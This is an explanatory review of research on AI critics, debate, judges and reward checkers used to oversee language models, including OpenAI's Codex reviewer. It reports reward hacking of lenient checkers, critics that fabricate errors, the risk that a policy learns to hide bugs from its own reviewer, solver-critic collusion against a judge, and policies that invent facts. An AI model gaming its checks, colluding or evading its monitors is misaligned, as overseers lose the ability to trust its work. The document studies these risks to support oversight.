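Training both sides of a debate is an older idea. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to argue about reading questions, giving them the wrong answer to defend half the time, and measured whether the judge chose the right answer more often. A developer training a policy also needs to know whether the policy's own answers improve and whether the critic has to learn alongside it.

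Kenton and colleagues believe that the critic needs to be updated during training. In their preliminary runs, critics that were not updated gave results similar to or worse than using no critic. This fits their wider view that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together are still a fixed source, so the solver can learn which errors get past both.

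Arcadia Alignment, an AI oversight research group, reached nearly the opposite result in 2026, but it selected among existing answers instead of training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which cost about $500. The judge, a smaller Qwen model, answered only "yes" or "no", and the probability it gave to "yes" was the solution's score.

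The researchers imitated a stronger solver by taking the highest-scoring of several solutions, and a stronger critic by taking the critique that lowered the score most. Suppose solution A scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 after three different critiques, while solution B scores 0.5 each time. A has the higher average, 0.6, but B wins if each solution is judged by its lowest score. Preferring B is an improvement if the third critique found a real flaw in A, but a mistake if it convinced the judge of a flaw that wasn't there.

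The study covered 28questions, made up of programming problems, visual puzzles, and proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. On the programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy while raising the judge's approval. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no clear difference to accuracy on any of the three task types. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the Lean proofs.

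A follow-up analysis found that much of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques, which makes the score less dependent on any single one. Selecting the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems when there was a rebuttal.

One of the study's examples shows that a critique can persuade the judge even when its calculation is wrong. The solver had guessed a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching network. A weak critique gave no case where the formula failed, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A strong critique used the example of a centre joined to two outer points, where the formula gives 6 steps, and stated that the true value was 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The true value is 5: one step to an outer point, one step back, and an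 average of three more to reach the other. The critique was right that the formula fails, but the judge did not object to its incorrect value.

The two studies can reach different results on untrained critics because they test different kinds of optimisation. Arcadia Alignment's method picks the best of the answers the model already writes to each question, so it cannot create a new habit that works on many questions, such as impersonating the judge. Reinforcement learning can create such a habit, and a critic trained at the same time may be able to adapt to it. Arcadia Alignment's researchers acknowledge this limitation and add that critic training might become useful only under more optimisation pressure than they applied. Kenton and colleagues give few details of their runs with frozen critics, so it is still uncertain how much a critic gains from training.

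### When does a critic improve the labels?

Developers can check whether a critic's advice makes a judge's verdicts more accurate before they train a policy on those verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests this on five pairs of models, without training any of them. In each pair, the stronger model writes an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and another copy of it acts as the critic. The weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, the stronger model argues for its own answer and there is no critic.

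The researchers measured the judge by its macro-F1 score, which averages its scores for identifying correct answers and for identifying wrong ones. If 60% of answers are correct and a judge accepts every answer, its accuracy is 60%, but its macro-F1 is only about 38% because it never identifies a wrong answer. The table also shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict. Each range covers two versions of the condition.

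| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 from the critic | Judge did its own checking, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 94–99% → 97–98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 78–88% → 91–100% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 98–100% → 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (not significant) | 67–82% → 16–31% |
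| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 61–67% → 25–53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so the size of the benefit depends partly on the prompt. In the three pairs that improved, the critic reduced false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points and left wrongful rejections about the same. False acceptances do more harm in training than wrongful rejections.

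The researchers conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. It must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when reading only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In all five pairs, the critic could verify answers better than it could produce them, but two pairs did not improve, so that ability is not enough. Both conditions failed in those two pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether meeting only one would be enough.

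Even a judge that checks the critic's advice may add little to the critic's verdict. In the three successful pairs, the advised judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's, so using the critic's verdict directly would have produced labels of about the same quality. The judge could still be useful once training begins, if it rejects bluffs that the critic has learned to make, but an experiment without training cannot test that.

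The critics in this study could also agree with the answer, and when they erred, it was usually by approving wrong answers. The critics trained at Google DeepMind made the opposite mistake because they were rewarded for opposing the solver. Developers who measure a cooperative critic's accuracy before training therefore can't assume it will make the same kinds of errors once it is rewarded for winning.

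When the researchers later added mathematics problems, the gpt-oss judge did better with a critic than with the solver's arguments alone. But it did no better than when it saw just the answer, with no arguments, so the critic may merely have offset the harm from the solver's one-sided persuasion. A fair test of a critic should therefore include a judge that sees just the answer.

Longer exchanges made little difference. In the successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether it saw one critique or a full debate with rebuttals. This agrees with Kenton and colleagues' result for their normal judge. Their weakened judge benefited from a rebuttal, but it faced a critic that had learned to fabricate errors.

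Advice can also fail because the critic cannot convey what it has learned to the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training only the critic, on solutions from a fixed model, with the true answers available. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have tended to keep its initial verdict. Using the critic directly as the reward would avoid this problem, but the critic would need to be accurate without the true answers used to train it here.

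### What carries over to human judges?

Some of these findings follow from the critic's incentives and would probably apply to human judges too. A critic rewarded for defeating the solver has a reason to exaggerate, whether the judge is a person or a model, so developers would need to limit what the critic can do and perhaps let the solver reply. People might discount capital letters and insults more easily than a small language model does. But a fabricated quotation takes time to check, and studies of over-reliance show that people often accept an AI's mistakes when it gives plausible reasons.

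The protection may transfer less well to human judges. The critic at Google DeepMind commented on every solution the policy wrote in training, but people would see critiques only for the answers they label, and a reward model would score the rest. The policy could then learn the critic's blind spots through the reward model, as in the lie-detector experiments. The critic would also stay the same between rounds of labelling unless developers retrained it, more like the frozen critics that brought no benefit in the preliminary runs.

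Kenton and colleagues caution that their judge and policy have similar designs and training data, whereas people who oversee a far more capable AI might fail in different ways. They think the comparison is more realistic if developers use each generation of models to judge the next. In that case, Kenton and colleagues expect people to write the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of judging the outputs themselves. They note that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, which nobody could read quickly enough to supply a reward.

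Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject, because each problem has a definite answer. On questions of taste or value, a judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from one that is merely persuasive. But the experiment made judging harder than it needs to be in one way, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a correct answer can follow from flawed reasoning. Even after finding a flaw, the judge sometimes had to solve the problem itself. A critic's advice might be easier to use when a single serious flaw is enough to reject an output, as with a security hole in a program.

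All of this also assumes that the solver and critic are trying to beat each other. If they are copies of the same model and already share a hidden aim, they could cooperate to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues intend debate training for models that are not yet misaligned enough to do this, and hope that competing for reward will keep those models from learning to cooperate in this way.

In a direct comparison, people became more accurate after reading a debate, while AI judges had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposing statements about little-known technologies. Each person chose between the statements, read one debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. People's accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued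 for one of the statements. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

People were still wrong more than 40% of the time after the debate, so their improvement is less impressive than it first appears. The researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The AI judges knew more to begin with, so the debates had less to correct. The debaters had not been trained against their judges, so Carro and colleagues measured how people respond to a capable debater, but not to one that has learned over thousands of attempts which arguments win their votes.

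## Which designs combine the two arrangements?

Developers can use critics as both advisers and reward signals in the same project. They can build two critics, a harsh one that sets rewards and a selective one that advises people, or they can let an AI judge set the reward while experts occasionally correct it. A critic can also help a model revise its answers without scoring them.

### Why OpenAI wants two kinds of critic

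OpenAI takes the first approach with Codex, its system for writing code. Codex also reviews proposed changes to a program, commenting on possible bugs before the changes are added. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) argues that this reviewer needs a different design from the automated checks that supply rewards in training.

The training checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise many false alarms. They can use extra information about each task, so they don't have to guess what the code is for. An AI reviewer in everyday use often has to guess, because programmers rarely write down everything they intend. If too many of its comments are wrong, people will stop reading them.

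In training, nobody spends time on a false alarm. It gives a good program a low reward, which wastes some of the training signal. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much of this a policy can tolerate when the errors are random. Their analysis depends on one number:

J = 1 − (share of good answers rejected) − (share of bad answers accepted)

J is the share of good answers a critic accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. If J is positive, good answers receive more reward than bad ones on average and the policy improves, though more slowly when J is smaller. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, training makes it worse. A strict critic that rejects half of all good programs but accepts only 5% of bad ones has a J of 0.45, so a policy can still learn from it.

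The formula gives harsh critics no advantage over lenient ones, since a critic that accepts half of all bad programs and rejects 5% of good ones has the same J. Experiments with random errors have given conflicting results on whether wrongful rejections or false acceptances do more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Rad and colleagues, with J at 0.3, a policy scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. With accurate rewards it scored 20.8. But *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of school mathematics in which random wrongful rejections did more harm.

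A harsh critic is easier to justify when errors are systematic, because a policy can exploit a false acceptance but gains nothing from a false alarm. Arunkumar and colleagues tested this with a program that allows or blocks an action according to ten factors, such as the user's role. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the program's decisions. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so they could calculate exactly which factors mattered in each decision.

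One of the deliberately faulty checkers tested only whether the factors the model named were enough to settle the decision. A model can satisfy this checker by naming nearly every factor. By the end of training, the checker's average score was 0.94, but the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. In one explanation, the model named eight factors when only three mattered. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.87.

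Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations. At the same error rate, lenient checkers did 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones. Lenient checkers were again more harmful in repeat runs, but the ratio was too uncertain to rely on.

False alarms still do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics experiment in which correcting a checker's wrongful rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. They also describe a policy that learned to put its answers in a box because a checker expected that format. The box is harmless, but Trębacz and colleagues worry that a policy trained to please a code checker might write overly cautious or stylised code that frustrates users. This is one of their reasons for not using the same critic in both roles.

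### When is a comment worth reading?

For the reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues want comments whose expected benefit outweighs their cost to the programmer:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and that the distraction and lost trust from a false alarm are as bad as losing another 20 minutes. The table applies the formula to four invented comments.

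| Comment | Chance that it is correct | Minutes saved if correct | Expected value in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable bug | 80% | 60 | +34 |
| Doubtful bug | 30% | 60 | −6 |
| Typo in a private notebook | 100% | 5 | −5 |
| Doubtful security hole | 30% | 1,000 | +276 |

With these figures, a comment about an ordinary bug is worth making only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct, while a possible security hole is worth mentioning even at 3%. How sure the reviewer should be before commenting therefore depends on how much damage the bug could do. For this reason, OpenAI lets programmers write instructions that set how much the reviewer reports, from only the most certain and serious problems to as many findings as possible.

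The same arithmetic shows why a reward critic and a reviewer should behave differently. Suppose a sensitive reviewer makes ten comments about ordinary bugs, and four are correct. The ten comments are worth 4 × 60 − 10 × 10 − 6 × 20, or 20 minutes. A selective reviewer makes four comments, and three are correct, which is worth 120 minutes. The selective reviewer is more useful to the programmer even though it misses a bug. The sensitive reviewer could be the better source of reward, because it catches the extra bug and no person has to check its false alarms.

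Checking can take much longer than 10 minutes. In a talk with the same title as the article, Trębacz (2025) described several comments that seemed wrong but turned out to be right after an hour's investigation. If checking takes an hour, a comment that would otherwise save an hour saves no time overall, even when it is certain to be correct. Trębacz added that experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain, so OpenAI's own measurements of the reviewer's accuracy are uncertain too.

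Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. OpenAI made the reviewer more accurate by letting it read the whole codebase and run the code. Training specifically for code review reduced the false alarms further.

Some context is still missing, as studies of other AI reviewers confirm. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers blamed incorrect AI comments on the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about the project. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) read 470 discussions of AI comments that developers had left unresolved on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In 112 of them, the developers said they had written the code that way on purpose. In one case, the AI suggested that the program handle a missing value, but the team preferred it to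 stop with an error. In another 67, the developers said the AI was wrong.

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 comments from CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, and developers' responses to them. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments and accepted 36.4%. They may be more likely to reply when they disagree, so the rejection rate among all comments could be lower.

### Does the reviewer still catch Codex's mistakes?

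By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company, and it also checks every change to OpenAI's own code. It comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead the author to edit the code, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people.

Cynthia and colleagues independently found a similar figure. Among 2,267 Codex comments on public Python projects, developers marked 54.8% as resolved, compared with 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot. Almost 89% of the resolved Codex comments concerned code that did not work properly. Copilot often suggested changes to documentation or style, which may be easier to accept, so its higher rate doesn't mean that its comments are better.

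An edit rate also doesn't measure the bugs a reviewer misses. Suppose Codex writes 100 bugs, the reviewer comments on 60, and authors fix half of those. If Codex then learns to hide its bugs so that the reviewer notices only 20, authors might still fix half, and the edit rate would stay at 50%. The number of useful comments would fall, but it would also fall if Codex had learned to write fewer bugs. To tell which had happened, people would need to examine a random sample of the changes the reviewer didn't comment on.

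Because the reviewer and the code writer are the same underlying model, the model might learn to avoid its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they cannot measure it directly. They compare the reviewer's results on Codex's code with its results on people's code, and conclude that it is similarly effective on both. However, in a test on known bugs, the reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in people's code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time to think. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it could not measure how many bugs both people and the reviewer miss.

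Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. In the talk, Trębacz said this over-reliance was already starting to appear. The utility formula does not include this risk. If programmers check less carefully because the reviewer found nothing, each bug it misses does more damage. OpenAI reports that fewer changes now need later bug fixes, which suggests the reviewer has helped so far, but the company gives no figures.

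*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) gives weak support to OpenAI's advice that AI reviewers should assist people rather than replace them. Among 3,109 changes proposed in projects that use AI coding agents, developers accepted 45.2% of those that only an AI had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. But people may not review changes that look unpromising, so the difference does not prove that human review improved the outcome.

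A model may learn to evade a detector that developers use as a training target, so a critic kept out of training could expose problems that the reward critic no longer catches. OpenAI's separation is only partial because the two tasks share a model. Trębacz also suggested that reactions to the reviewer's comments could provide extra training signals, which would make the reviewer less independent if they eventually shaped the code writer's reward. Even if they didn't, developers who repeatedly adjusted Codex until the reviewer stopped objecting would be selecting for code that the reviewer approves.

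OpenAI has not published an experiment that compares two separate critics with one shared critic. Its argument for separating them is reasonable, but the deployment figures show only that many people find the reviewer useful.

### Expert feedback that updates an AI judge

A separate reviewer can reveal a problem with the reward but does not correct it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies a design in which experts correct the reward by giving the AI judge written advice.

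The policy first trains against the AI judge, called the proxy, until the expert's opinion of the policy's answers starts to fall. The developers then stop training, collect the expert's written comments on the latest answers, use them to update the proxy, and resume training. Wolf and colleagues had used a similar cycle with choices between answers, but comments can also explain why one answer is better than another.

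Ye and Benton tested the method on two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an alignment research project. In both tasks, the proxy began as a copy of the policy. A much stronger Claude model served as the expert, writing a detailed critique of each answer and then scoring the answer out of 100.

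For comparison, the researchers trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using around 100,000 judgements or more. This raised scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table gives the share of that improvement each of the other methods achieved, and how many times fewer expert judgements it needed.

| Source of the reward | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
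|---|---|---|
| Proxy without updates | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with updated instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Updating the instructions meant turning the expert's comments into a rubric or adding some of the expert's assessments as examples. This helped with stories, but for research plans the updated proxy did no better than the original. Most of the benefit came in the first round. The researchers think that after a policy has trained against a proxy, the proxy becomes increasingly difficult to correct by changing its instructions.

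Fine-tuning the proxy's weights worked much better. In this version, the researchers updated the proxy at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 training steps, without waiting for a decline. The proxy was robust enough that the exact interval made little difference.

The comments mattered more than the scores. When the researchers trained the proxy to predict only the expert's scores, the policy over-optimised within 200 steps in every round, even with the larger amount of expert data. When they trained the proxy only on the comments, it worked as well as one trained on both. This is useful for human experts, who may find it easier to explain a story's weaknesses than to choose between a score of 71 and 74.

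The proxy that learned from comments wrote out its own assessment before giving a score, while the one that learned from scores gave a score immediately. Some of the difference between the two may therefore come from reasoning before scoring rather than from the expert's comments.

Ye and Benton also tested whether the updates improved the proxy or only corrected the policy during training. They trained new policies from scratch, each with the proxy from a different round. The first-round proxy, which had seen only the untrained model's stories, could not produce the full improvement, but the second- and third-round proxies could. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories, but the later two agreed more on stories that policies wrote after several hundred steps. Feedback on a trained policy's stories had taught the proxy about faults it would not otherwise have seen.

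The main caveat is that no human expert took part. The stand-in expert could write thousands of careful critiques without getting tired or changing its standards, though its scores for the same story still varied by 4 or 5 points. Its scores were also the measure of success, so any consistent mistake in them would look like good work. When the researchers kept training directly on those scores, the policy's answers eventually became repetitive, so even a reliable expert does not make unlimited training safe.

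Using people would also take a lot of time. Getting 80% of the improvement in stories took about 7,500 expert judgements, which would take people 1,250 hours at 10 minutes each. This is practical for a large company, but perhaps not if the experts are scarce or each answer takes a day to evaluate.

### How should developers spend scarce expert judgements?

Ye and Benton tried choosing stories on which the proxy's scores varied most, or on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method produced a better proxy than picking stories at random. In a separate experiment on small language models, random checks also worked surprisingly well.

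Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used trusted judgements as audits. An ordinary reward model set the reward for most answers. When an answer was audited, a trusted score replaced the ordinary one, and the policy received a penalty if the ordinary score had been far too high. Two larger reward models, again standing in for people, produced the trusted score. The audits changed the policy's reward but not the ordinary reward model.

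The researchers varied how often they audited, and adjusted the size of the fine to keep the expected fine the same. For example, suppose an answer exceeds the permitted gap between the two scores by 0.5. With a 2% chance of an audit and a multiplier of 50, the fine is 25. With a 20% chance and a multiplier of 5, it is 2.5. The expected fine is 0.5 in both cases.

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. AI judges from another model family preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's 71.4% of the time with a 20% audit rate, 67.2% with a 2% rate, and 66.6% with no audits. The researchers believe noise is part of the reason, because a few huge fines can dominate an update and hide the information in the other answers.

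Auditing 20% of answers would be impractical for people, because the policy wrote about 307,000 answers in training and 20% of those is more than 60,000. Even 2% is about 6,000, and audits at that rate barely helped. Expert judgements might help more if they were also used to improve the proxy, as in Ye and Benton's method, because the proxy applies what it has learned to every later answer.

Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits, which resemble confidence-based routing. They checked an answer when the ordinary reward model scored it much higher than another reward model did. Per audit, this worked about as well as checking at random. Unlike random audits, targeted audits have a disagreement threshold that the policy can learn, and the policy may have begun to keep its answers just below it. This effect was small and could be due to chance.

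Random selection is not always enough. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models that grade themselves, in which true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. The true answers replaced the model's own votes, which may explain why the choice of problems mattered more there.

Updating a judge does not remove all its weaknesses either. Gupta and Joshi describe researchers who found short pieces of text that made a judge approve almost anything, then trained the judge to reject them. The average number of false acceptances in a training run fell from 655 to 42. But when they searched again, they found new text that fooled the retrained judges about 9% to 31% of the time.

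### A critic that gives advice instead of a score

Both previous designs still use a critic's score as a reward. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, avoid this by having a weaker model suggest how a stronger one could improve its answer. The weaker model does not need to know the right answer, since it might only suggest that the stronger one has overlooked a condition or should check a special case.

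The first test of the idea involved no training. A strong model answered a question, a weak model critiqued the answer, and the strong model revised it. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the strong model solved 71.7% at the first attempt and 75.0% after a critique, a gain of two problems. The weak model could solve only 40% on its own.

They then examined the effect of misleading critiques. Using the correct answers, they looked for a helpful critique that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a misleading critique that had done the reverse. They reused each critique for all the strong model's attempts at the same question. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded on difficult science questions and on prompts with precise instructions, such as a required format.

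| What the strong model received | Science, 4 attempts | Science, 16 attempts | Instructions, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 74.8% | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A new critique of each answer | 77.3% | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| One helpful critique | 80.3% | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| One random critique | 72.2% | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| One misleading critique | 68.2% | 83.3% | 88.0% |

With four attempts at each science question, a misleading critique lowered the success rate by more than 6 points compared with no critique. But on the instruction prompts, even a misleading critique appeared to help by 10 points. This suggests that much of the improvement came from having a second try. Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique, which would have separated the effect of the second try from that of the critique.

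### Learning from a critique word by word

The researchers next trained the strong model to answer as though it had already received good advice. The strong model first wrote eight answers to each prompt, then revised them after the weak critic commented on each one. The researchers kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a further check for relevance and usefulness.

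They compared two versions of the same model as each read the original answer. One version, the teacher, could also see the critique. At every word, both versions gave probabilities for the next word, and training moved the student, the version without the critique, towards the teacher's probabilities. This method resembles Cursor's use of hints. They did not train the model to copy the revised answer, as developers do in the revision stage of Constitutional AI.

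For example, suppose an answer forgets to check whether a number can be negative. At one point, the student gives a 70% probability to "therefore" and 30% to "unless". The teacher has read a comment about the missing case, so it gives 20% and 80%. The size of the disagreement is the KL divergence:

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) ≈ 0.58

The divergence falls to zero when the student gives the same probabilities as the teacher. Unlike a reward, this method corrects the model at every word. After each round, the model writes new answers and the critic comments on those, so the advice addresses the model's current mistakes.

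On the instruction prompts, the share of correct answers rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and was still near that peak when training ended. On the science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3%. The science test had only 121 questions, so the peak was only about five correct answers above the starting point. The training results compare the model only with its starting point, not with simpler ways of using the same data.

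The filter is the method's greatest weakness. The researchers needed to know whether each revised answer was correct to decide which critiques to keep. But the method is supposed to help when developers don't know the correct answers, since developers who do can already use them as a reward. Without those answers, a person or an AI judge would have to do the filtering. If a critique led to a persuasive wrong answer and the judge approved it, the model would learn the mistake in detail.

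### Comparing the designs

The table sets out how the three designs differ in practice.

| | Separate critics for training and review | AI judge updated by experts | Critiques without scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | Programmers check each comment | Experts write thousands of assessments | Little if the correct answers are known; otherwise someone has to filter the critiques |
| Exposure to gaming | High for the reward critic; lower for the reviewer if developers keep it out of training | High between updates | Low with a reliable filter |
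| When the critic is wrong | False alarms slow learning or waste programmers' time; missed bugs may earn rewards or reach users | Training reinforces the error until an update corrects it | The filter may catch the error; otherwise the policy learns it |

An error is hardest to undo in the second design. Ye and Benton found that a policy was hard to repair once it had over-optimised, so correcting the proxy late may not correct the policy. When they updated the proxy by rewriting its instructions, they therefore checked for a decline every 50 steps, using 100 expert judgements each time. Updating at fixed intervals saves some of these checks, but an interval that suits one task could be too long for another.

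Wang and colleagues give an example of how completely a policy can adopt a judge's preferences between one correction and the next. Their two ordinary reward models could not check facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained against it invented information about at least 97% of the fictional books, towns and other things the researchers asked about. The other gave higher scores to advice on how to find an answer, and policies trained against it left most factual questions unanswered. A single expert comment on either habit could have been valuable if it came early enough.

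Critiques without scores avoid this direct incentive, because the policy gets no reward for the critic's approval. But the filter still determines which critiques the policy learns from. A filter that favoured long answers, for instance, would tend to keep critiques that made answers longer. This effect would probably build up more slowly than in reinforcement learning, but Jin and colleagues could not measure it because they filtered for correct answers.

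If people had to write the critiques, the third design would be the most expensive. The 2,500 instruction prompts, with eight answers each, required 20,000 critiques in every pass. People might instead check a sample of model-written critiques, though they could still overlook what the critic had left out.

Developers could also combine the designs by having a critic advise the expert. Ye and Benton's expert worked without help, but human experts may need advice on long or technical answers. If the critic shares the proxy's blind spots, the expert may approve the answers that most need correcting. A critic that developers have kept out of training would be safer, especially if the experts record their own opinion before reading its comments. Training a critic alongside the policy is another way to keep up with new mistakes, and it takes less expert time. However, a critic rewarded for winning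 arguments is less suitable as an adviser to the experts.
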